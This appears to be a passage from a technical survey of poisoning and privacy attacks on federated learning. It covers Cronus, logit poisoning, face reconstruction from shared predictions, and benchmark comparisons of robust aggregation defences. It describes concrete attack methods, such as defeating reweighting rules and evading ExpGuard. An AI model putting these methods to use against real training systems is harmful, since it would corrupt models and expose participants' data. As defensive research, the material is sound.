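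The method also needs public data that resemble the private data. Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta (2024), in *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning*, tried two public image sets for CIFAR-100 and got poor accuracy with both, so they reused the private training images as the public set. Hospitals may find it hard to obtain enough public patient records.

Messages can still be long when participants share predictions, because each public example needs one number for each class. Chang and colleagues used 10,000 public examples, so a participant sends 100,000 numbers for 10 classes and a million for 100 classes. On the shopping records, using a random 2,000 examples per round reduced accuracy only from 89.6% to 88.4%. Cronus always shortens the list that the server filters at one time, which has only as many entries as there are classes.

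### Membership tests on Cronus

Chang and colleagues ran the gradient-based membership attack from 2018 on FedAvg and Cronus, again with four participants and an attacker who knew half of the target's training records. The server was the attacker. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Data | FedAvg, server observes | Cronus, server observes | FedAvg, server raises error | Cronus, server raises error |
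|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 77.1% | 54.6% | 84.9% | 54.9% |
| House numbers | 64.8% | 55.6% | 67.3% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.9% | 57.0% | 80.5% | 57.8% |

(The paper's text gives 78.1% and 51.7% for the passive attack on shopping records.)

This difference is large, but FedAvg can leak less if participants use a training method that penalises differences between members and non-members. On CIFAR-10, this method reduced the attack's success against FedAvg from 79.9% to 59.9%, close to the figure for Cronus. It made no difference on house numbers.

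The test of Cronus also used a weaker attack than a server could make. The server first trained a copy of the participant's model on the predictions it had received, then attacked the copy. The public examples didn't include the target record, so the copy had not been trained on it. A server that chooses the public examples could add the record and read the participant's own prediction for it.

### Too few participants for the theorem

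Chang and colleagues base their guarantee against poisoning on the filter's theorem, which requires about (d/ε) · log d participants. In Cronus, d is the number of classes, which reduces the required number of participants by a factor of more than 100,000. The experiments with 100 classes still had far fewer than required, with 16 honest and 15 malicious participants. With ε = 15/31, the formula gives about 950, ignoring the theorem's unstated constant. For 10 classes it gives about 47, which is more than the 31 participants in the CIFAR-10 tests but fewer than the 63 in the house-number tests.

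The filter as printed in the paper would also never remove anything, so it would always return the plain mean. It stops once the largest variance is at most 9, a threshold meant for data whose honest points have variance 1. But two lists of probabilities can't be more than √2 apart, so their variance in any direction is at most (√2)²/4 = 0.5. In their experiments, Chang and colleagues instead removed a fixed share of the predictions, ε/2, in each of two passes. That may work well, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

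### Ten thousand small filters

Filtering each public example separately resembles the chunked filtering that HIDRA exploited, but with 10,000 chunks of 10 numbers each. If every chunk had an error of the same size, the Euclidean norm of the total error would be √10,000 = 100 times that of one chunk.

But each prediction is bounded. Even in a plain mean, a malicious share ε can move the average prediction for one example by at most ε√2, or 0.28 if a fifth of participants are malicious. Participants then train on the average loss over the public examples, so doubling the number of examples doesn't double the damage. Roux and colleagues show that the attackers change the training gradient for an example by at most

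√2 · C · ε

where C depends on the model and the example but not on the predictions. Model size may still matter through C, which measures how strongly changes in the parameters affect the model's output. A larger model could have a larger C.

A bounded shift can still change a label. Suppose honest participants give an image a 0.5 probability of being a cat and 0.3 of being a dog. If a fifth of participants are malicious and all answer "dog" with certainty, the averages become 0.40 for cat and 0.44 for dog. Attackers who make up a share ε of participants can change the label whenever the honest participants' average favors it over the attackers' choice by less than ε/(1 − ε). This threshold is 0.25 for a malicious share of 20% and 0.82 for 45%.

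Filtering each example separately can also miss a participant whose predictions are slightly odd on all 10,000 examples. The participant may not stand out on any one example, though the pattern would be obvious across the whole set.

### Poisoned predictions and the replies

Roux and colleagues tested attacks on a variant in which the server sends out a model's parameters but receives only predictions. Nine of the 20 participants were malicious, all participants had similar data, and the attackers saw the honest predictions before sending their own. When the attackers agreed on random labels, accuracy on CINIC-10, a set of small photographs, fell only from 80.2% to 76.9%. FedAvg, in which participants send parameters, collapsed when 10% of them sent random noise.

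Two other attacks did much more damage. In one, the attackers choose the class that the honest participants consider least likely. In the other, they choose the class least similar to the honest answer, for instance "dog" for a picture of a ship. The similarities came from a separately trained model, which real attackers may not have.

| Attack | Plain mean | Geometric median | Cronus filter | ExpGuard |
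|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label | 76.9% | 79.3% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Least likely class | 54.6% | 75.0% | 71.1% | 77.4% |
| Least similar class | 45.9% | 71.2% | 65.9% | 79.2% |

ExpGuard is Roux and colleagues' own defence. For each public example, the server measures how far each participant's prediction lies from the average along the direction of largest variance. It adds these distances over all the examples to get a score s, and multiplies the participant's weight by e^(−s). The weights carry over to the next round, so a participant who is repeatedly a little off soon has almost no influence. By combining evidence from all the examples, ExpGuard makes up for much of what is lost when each example is filtered separately. The server must recognise participants from one round to the next, so ExpGuard suits hospitals better than phones.

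Roux and colleagues then found an attack that evades ExpGuard. For each example, the attackers copy whichever honest participant's prediction does the most harm. Each copied prediction looks ordinary because an honest participant sent the same one. This lowered ExpGuard's accuracy to about 73% in both versions of the attack. The plain mean did slightly better than ExpGuard against these disguised attacks, but far worse against the open ones.

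All of this assumes that participants send probabilities. Some systems, including FedMD, let them send logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Logits have no upper limit. If nine participants send (2, 1) for two classes and a tenth sends (−90, 90), the average is (−7.2, 9.9), which converts to near-certainty in the wrong class. A single participant can therefore change the result, much as one can replace a model under plain averaging.

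Yu, Zhu and Hu (2024), in *Logit Poisoning Attack in Distillation-based Federated Learning and its Countermeasures*, describe an attack that shuffles the scores among the classes and then enlarges them. Their defence gives less weight to participants whose scores lie far from an estimate of the honest ones, but they tested it only on MNIST. *Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (2024) also aims for confident wrong predictions, and *Peak-Controlled Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (2024) reports larger losses of accuracy with a version that makes the wrong answers more plausible. A server can convert all scores to probabilities before averaging them, which prevents attackers from gaining influence through the sheer size of their scores.

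### Recovering faces from predictions

Takahashi, Liu and Liu (2023), in *Breaching FedMD*, show that a server can reconstruct faces from predictions on public photographs. The participants' models learn to recognise people, and each person is a class. The attack uses the fact that a participant's model is more confident about its private photographs than a model that never saw them:

1. The server trains its own model on the public data.
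2. For each public photograph, it pairs its own model's prediction with the participant's.
3. It trains a second network to turn such a pair back into the photograph.
4. To reconstruct a person the participant trained on, it makes up the pair that a private photograph should produce, in which the participant's model is certain and the server's is less so. The second network turns this pair into a face.

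The server never receives a prediction for a private photograph, but it needs public pictures of other people. In these tests it also had pictures of the targets that were masked, blurred or taken when they were much younger.

With ten participants using FedMD, the attack succeeded for 63.5% to 79% of the 200 targets, depending on the dataset, while an earlier attack succeeded for at most 10%. In DS-FL, a system that uses unlabelled public data, the new attack succeeded for only about 15% of targets on two of the three datasets. An attack counted as successful if its image resembled the target's average private photograph more than anyone else's average or any public one. The attack therefore produces a typical picture of a person, and Takahashi and colleagues say it can't recover an exact photograph. They also found that gradients leak more than predictions.

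In the main experiments, the server generated a rough picture of each target from the altered public photographs and used it to guide the reconstruction. Without the rough picture, the attack on FedMD still succeeded for 65.5% to 76.5% of targets.

### Inferring labels and membership

Predictions also reveal which classes are common in a participant's data. *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation* (Shi, Ouyang and Wang, 2025) trained a classifier on data that overrepresented cats and trucks. For pictures of horses, it gave "horse" an average probability of 0.57, followed by the two overrepresented classes, "cat" at 0.22 and "truck" at 0.07.

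A server can estimate the share of each class in a participant's private data by averaging the participant's predictions over a public set with equal numbers of every class. For a hospital, these shares could be the proportions of patients with each diagnosis. In one CIFAR-10 test with DS-FL, the estimate for the worst class was off by 10 percentage points on average, compared with 20 for random guessing. FedMD leaked less because its participants train on the public data first, but this advantage shrank when the public and private data differed.

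Shi and colleagues also carry out the membership attack that Chang and colleagues left out, in which the server slips the target record into the public set. The server then has to estimate how confident a model would be on that record without having trained on it. To do this, it uses other participants whose data have a similar mix of classes, or trains new models on the target participant's predictions for other public examples. Shi and colleagues report that the attack finds many members with few false alarms in all three systems they tested, including Cronus.

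A participant could check whether any public examples match its own records, but refusing to label a match would reveal that it holds that record. It could instead label the match using a model trained without that record, but this requires extra training.

### Adding noise to predictions

Differential privacy would limit all these leaks, but the noise it needs grows with the length of the whole message. One list of probabilities has a length of at most 1, so 10,000 lists together can have a length of 100. To hide a participant's entire contribution as in the earlier calculation, the server would add noise with a standard deviation of 100 to each summed probability. With 32 participants, each average would have noise of about 3, while probabilities only range from 0 to 1. Using fewer public examples would reduce the noise, but using a smaller model would not.

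Chang and colleagues found that neither FedAvg nor Cronus learned much under this kind of protection when there were few participants. They also tried protecting single records on the house-number data, with 32 participants and a privacy budget of 15.4. Cronus reached 85.8% accuracy and FedAvg 65.7%, but a participant training alone without noise reached about 87%.

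## Measured comparisons of the defences

In 2019 Chang and colleagues compared Cronus, their prediction-sharing system, with six ways of combining parameters: the plain mean, the median, Krum, Bulyan and two reweighting rules, which give less weight to updates far from the average. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest because it predates most of the defences and attacks in later tests, but it is part of their case against sharing parameters.

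The attackers flipped labels, sent values arbitrarily far from the honest average, shifted every parameter slightly as in *A Little Is Enough*, or used a new attack on reweighting rules. The table gives the accuracy under whichever attack did the most harm.

| Data | Mean | Median | Reweighting, exponential | Reweighting, logarithmic | Bulyan | Krum | Cronus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN house numbers | 0.9% | 14.5% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 15.5% | 16.2% | 89.8% |
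| MNIST digits | 9.6% | 91.5% | 25.3% | 12.7% | 94.1% | 89.9% | 93.7% |
| Shopping records | 1.1% | 12.5% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 81.8% | 49.6% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 11.3% | 15.1% | 14.2% | 12.8% | 75.6% | 18.0% | 78.0% |

(The paper's full results give 95.0%, not 93.7%, as Cronus's lowest accuracy on MNIST.)

Guessing would score about 1% on the shopping records, which have 100 classes, and about 10% on the other datasets. One malicious participant was enough to ruin the mean. Without an attack, Krum reached only 72.1% on the shopping records, less than the 76.3% that participants averaged by training alone.

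### The attack on reweighting rules

A reweighting rule starts by giving every update the same weight and computing the mean. It then lowers the weight of each update according to its distance from that mean, computes a new weighted mean, and repeats. In the exponential version, the new weight is

w_i ← w_i · e^(−distance from the mean)

Two attackers can exploit the equal starting weights. One sends a value far from the honest ones, and the other sends the value that the mean will then have. In the earlier example with eight honest values near 0 and false values of 900 and 100, the first mean is 100. The second attacker's value equals this mean, so it keeps a weight of 1, while each honest weight falls to e^(−100), which is practically zero. The next mean is therefore again 100, and the attackers can produce any other mean in the same way.

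The logarithmic version weights each update by the negative logarithm of its share of the total distance. The weight has no upper limit as the distance approaches zero, so the same attack works. Starting from the median would stop the attack in this example, because the median of the ten values is about 0.

Chang and colleagues say both reweighting rules withstood all the older attacks. Their full results mostly support this, but accuracy on MNIST fell to 12.7% under the logarithmic rule when attackers simply sent values far from the honest participants' average.

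### Unequal numbers of attackers

In the 2019 table, Chang and colleagues tested each rule against nearly as many attackers as it is said to tolerate, so the results don't rank the rules under equal conditions. On house numbers, 32 honest participants faced one attacker under the mean (3% of all participants), 9 under Bulyan (22%), 29 under Krum (48%), and 31 under the median and Cronus (49%).

If 31 of the 63 participants are attackers and all send a huge value for some parameter, the median is the largest of the 32 honest values. For Gaussian updates, that value lies about 2.07σ above the honest average. When only a fifth of participants are malicious, the median shifts by 0.32σ. Its collapse in this test is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform with fewer attackers.

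Cronus did well even with almost as many attackers as honest participants, but none of the attacks targeted its filter. Roux and colleagues later damaged Cronus much more with carefully chosen wrong labels.

Some of the paper's summary figures are also wrong. It gives the median's accuracy under attack on shopping records as 0.75 of its normal value, but accuracy fell from 93.0% to 12.5%, a ratio of 0.13. The 0.75 matches the 69.3% accuracy under the small-shift attack, which wasn't the most harmful one.

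### A benchmark of 17 defences

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested 17 defences against 15 attacks under common conditions. They trained LeNet-5, a small image network, on MNIST and the much larger ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Participants had either similar data or unequal mixes of classes, and sent an update after one training step or after several passes over their own data.

FLAME groups updates by direction, keeps the main group, clips its updates to the median length and adds noise. In FLTrust, the server computes its own update from a small clean dataset and rescales every participant's update to the same length. It then averages the participants' updates, weighting each by its cosine with the server's update and ignoring those with negative cosines. If the server's update is (1, 0) and a participant sends (3, 4), the cosine is 0.6, so the server uses (0.6, 0.8) with a weight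 of 0.6. If an attacker sends (−50, 0), the cosine is −1 and the update is ignored. Because the rescaled updates all have the same length as the server's update, their average can never be longer than it.

The next table averages the results over both kinds of data and both training methods. The first two columns of figures show accuracy under eight untargeted attacks. The last two show how often seven targeted attacks, mostly backdoors, produced the attacker's label, so lower is better. Multi-Krum averages the updates that Krum scores best.

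| Defence | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Targeted success, MNIST | Targeted success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Geometric median | 59.5% | 66.8% | 62.5% | 51.7% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
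| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| Bulyan | 56.4% | 63.0% | 27.8% | 11.3% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |

FLTrust and DnC, which removes outliers along the direction of largest variance, came first and second against untargeted attacks on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan did worse than the plain mean against untargeted attacks on MNIST but were the best three defences against targeted attacks on CIFAR-10. One likely reason for the difference is that several of the untargeted attacks keep false updates close to honest ones, and one is designed to find an update that Krum will select. FLTrust stopped most targeted attacks on MNIST but let nearly half succeed on CIFAR-10.

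DnC's high rank may overstate its strength, because none of the 15 attacks specifically targeted filters of its kind. Choudhary and colleagues showed that attackers can defeat it with a decoy.

The defences did much worse against untargeted attacks when participants had different data. With one training step per round on MNIST, average accuracy fell from 95.1% to 66.1% for DnC, from 94.4% to 55.0% for FLAME and from 91.9% to 52.3% for the median. FLTrust fell only from 95.4% to 88.3%. Untargeted attacks did more harm when participants took one training step per round, while most targeted attacks worked better when participants made several passes over their local data.

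In a separate test on MNIST, Zhang and colleagues raised the number of attackers from 5 to 24 among 50 participants. Krum lost about 35 points of accuracy and FLAME about 20, but FLTrust and DnC lost about 1. DnC took 735 times as long as the plain mean, compared with 15 to 53 times for Krum, Bulyan and the two kinds of median. The plain mean, the baseline for these ratios, was very fast to compute on the small network tested.

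### How the choice of attack changes the ranking

Random noise was the most harmful untargeted attack on CIFAR-10 on average across all the defences, and reversing the sign of the update was the third most harmful. Many defences stop these crude attacks easily, but both rank highly because they do great damage to defences that look for outliers without using robust statistics such as medians.

The small-shift attack from *A Little Is Enough* lowered accuracy by an average of 37 points on MNIST but about 1 on CIFAR-10. In the 2019 tests, by contrast, it was nearly harmless on MNIST and reduced Krum's accuracy to 18% on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues attribute their weak CIFAR-10 result to the formula that sets the size of the shift, which gave low values there. The formula depends only on the numbers of participants and attackers. As they write it, 24 attackers among 50 participants would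 shift each parameter by 1.43 standard deviations, but 4 among 20 would shift it by 0.16. The attack can therefore look weak because there are few attackers, even when a larger shift would have gone unnoticed.

### Common errors in testing defences

Khan and colleagues looked for weaknesses in the experiments of 50 papers on defences, then repeated tests of three defences: the trimmed mean, FLDetector and FedRecover. FLDetector predicts each participant's next update from earlier ones and removes participants who repeatedly deviate from the prediction. FedRecover tries to repair a model after an attack by estimating what training without the attackers would have produced.

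| Weakness | Share of papers | What the new tests found |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST is the only dataset | About 30% | With federated averaging, the attack cost the trimmed mean at most about 2 points on MNIST, but up to 50 on CIFAR-10 |
| All participants have similar data | About 50% | The trimmed mean lost more accuracy when data differed |
| Participants send one gradient per round | About 40% | Slower training gave attackers more rounds in which to do harm, and the trimmed mean fell from 92% to 80% on MNIST |
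| No test with many phones | About 76% | FLDetector and FedRecover need a history that most phones can't provide |
| Only simple attacks | About 40% | A tailored attack got malicious participants past FLDetector in all but one set-up |
| Only overall accuracy | About 96% | Accuracy varied widely between participants |

Usually, 20% of the participants were malicious. On Fashion-MNIST, when the participants' data differed moderately, an attack lowered the model's accuracy under the trimmed mean from 88% to 80%. When the data differed more, the same attack lowered it from 86% to 59%, and a stronger one lowered it to 51%. Updates from participants with different data are further apart, which makes false updates easier to hide.

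FLDetector found every malicious participant on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, even after Khan and colleagues slightly altered the images or labels. It found none on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters grouped by writer.

FedRecover did worse on harder tasks. After an attack, it left accuracy 11 points below normal on FEMNIST and 19 points below on CIFAR-10. In one comparison, it reached about 76% accuracy, while retraining from scratch with only the honest participants reached about 80% using the same number of their updates. It also had to store about 200 gigabytes of old updates for one MNIST test.

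Khan and colleagues also tested the plain mean on text from more than 300,000 Stack Overflow users, with 50 selected per round. An untargeted attack did serious damage when 20% were malicious. The paper reports no effect below 5% in one place and below 2% in another. This supports the view that the attacker's main difficulty is controlling enough phones, but it doesn't apply to a group of ten hospitals.

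### Tests from 2026

Mouri and colleagues tested defences against XFED, the attack in which malicious participants don't communicate, and ranked them very differently from the 2025 benchmark. The table shows by how many percentage points the attack reduced accuracy when 20% of participants were malicious. SignGuard, clipped clustering and FreqFed try to separate honest from malicious updates by grouping them.

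| Defence | Loss on MNIST | Loss on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 81 | 77 |
| SignGuard | 81 | 28 |
| FreqFed | 81 | 30 |
| Clipped clustering | 80 | 63 |
| FLAME | 79 | 68 |
| Trimmed mean | 15 | 51 |
| Multi-Krum | 13 | 22 |
| Median | 12 | 26 |
| FLTrust | 7 | 9 |

On MNIST, the four defences that group updates did barely better than the plain mean, while the much simpler median lost only 12 points. This is probably because a grouping method gives false updates full weight once it accepts them, whereas the median still limits how far they can move each parameter. The results also qualify Khan and colleagues' claim that MNIST is naturally robust, which fitted their tests of federated averaging but not those with one gradient per round.

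FLTrust did best again, though it depends on its clean data being representative. On the shopping records, its accuracy fell from 73.9% to 61.9% when Mouri and colleagues made the mix of classes in the clean data more uneven. If no representative clean data are available, they recommend Multi-Krum when fewer than 20% of clients are malicious.

The comparison of XFED with older attacks is less reliable than the results for XFED alone, because several figures for the older attacks are identical across different set-ups, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

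Zhang and colleagues (a different Zhang) tested EnCAgg, the defence that compresses updates to two numbers and relies on some participants known to be honest. The next table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 by 20 participants.

| Defence | No attack | Small shift, 10% malicious | Small shift, 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 82.0% | 37.1% | 16.8% |
| Median | 62.1% | 31.9% | 16.5% |
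| Trimmed mean | 81.2% | 36.2% | 16.7% |
| Krum | 73.5% | 73.3% | 17.2% |
| FLTrust | 80.6% | 56.5% | 20.2% |
| FLGuardian | 81.4% | 80.4% | 16.6% |
| EnCAgg | 81.6% | 81.0% | 80.7% |

FLGuardian groups updates layer by layer. When 10% of participants were malicious, it did about as well as EnCAgg, and unlike EnCAgg it doesn't need any participants known to be honest. When 60% were malicious, EnCAgg did clearly better because it could use those known honest participants, while no rule that relies on an honest majority can work at that level.

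FLTrust lost 24 points with only two attackers, so it doesn't withstand every attack, despite its success in the other studies. Krum lost almost nothing here, although the small-shift attack defeated it in 2019 when nearly half the participants were malicious.

The attack in these tests was probably stronger than the original. With 2 attackers among 20 participants, the original formula allows a shift of at most about 0.13 standard deviations, which would move a plain mean by only 0.013. Such a small shift seems unlikely to have caused a loss of 45 points, since the same-named attack caused an average loss of about 1 point in the benchmark with the same network and dataset.

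EnCAgg's tests also included a news-recommendation task with 50 participants, where guessing scores 50. Without any attack, plain averaging scored 65.2, the median 54.1 and Krum 52.9, so the median and Krum lost most of plain averaging's gain over guessing. People read different news, so many useful changes may appear in only a few participants' updates, as with the rare word that a median would ignore.

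### Whether any test isolates model size

To directly test whether a larger model is easier to poison, researchers would have to vary its size while keeping the task, the data split, the attack and the share of malicious clients the same. The main comparisons above don't do this. In the 2025 benchmark, for example, the larger network was also trained on the harder dataset.

Some results show that other factors can matter more than model size. Khan and colleagues used essentially the same network and the same malicious share for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and FEMNIST, yet under federated averaging the trimmed mean lost much more accuracy on the last two than on MNIST. In the 2019 tests, the small-shift attack lowered Bulyan's accuracy by 79 points on house numbers but only 13 on CIFAR-10, where the network was larger and the malicious share about the same. XFED lowered accuracy by 60 points under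 plain averaging and 56 under FLAME on a simple regression model far smaller than the neural networks in the other tests.

Mouri and colleagues also report tests with different network architectures. These come closer to isolating the effect of model size, but changing the architecture changes how a model trains as well as its size.

Hoang's experiments with random features are a more direct test, because they kept the task and the poisoning rate fixed as the model grew. But those models had only one trainable layer. Choudhary and colleagues measured the growth with √d for a filter that worked in chunks.

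A similar test on neural networks could train one architecture at several widths and retune the learning rate for each. It would also have to measure the total variance of the honest updates, because the theory predicts a larger error only if that variance grows with the model.

### The defences side by side

In this table, K is the number of participants and d is the number of parameters. The third column applies when the spread of honest updates in each coordinate does not change as d grows. The computation figures omit logarithmic factors and the number of repeated passes.

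| Defence | Malicious share tolerated | Growth of error with d | Server's cost | Attack that defeated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | None | Unlimited at any d | K·d | One very large update |
| Norm clipping | No fixed limit | In proportion to the clipping bound | K·d | Backdoors in text models |
| Median | Below 1/2 | √d | K·d | Small shifts; extreme values when nearly half are malicious |
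| Trimmed mean | Up to the share trimmed at each end | √d | K·d | Small shifts; attacks tailored to the rule |
| Geometric median | Below 1/2 | √d | K·d | Backdoors in the 2025 benchmark |
| Krum | Just under 1/2 | √d | K²·d | Small shifts with many attackers |
| Bulyan | Just under 1/4 | √d | K²·d | Small shifts |
| Reweighting by distance | Just under 1/2 claimed; two attackers suffice | Unlimited at any d | K·d | A distant update paired with one at the resulting mean |
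| Variance filter in chunks | Below 1/2 | √d | d × (chunk length)² | HIDRA |
| Variance filter on whole updates (RandEigen) | 1/12 in the proof, about 1/3 in tests | √d if participants are few | K²·d or less | None in its own tests, which didn't tailor an attack to it |
| FLTrust | No majority needed, but clean data | In proportion to the server's own update | K·d | Small shifts in the EnCAgg tests |
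| Prediction sharing with the Cronus filter | Below 1/2 | No direct growth | (Number of classes)³ per public example | Wrong labels least similar to the honest answer |
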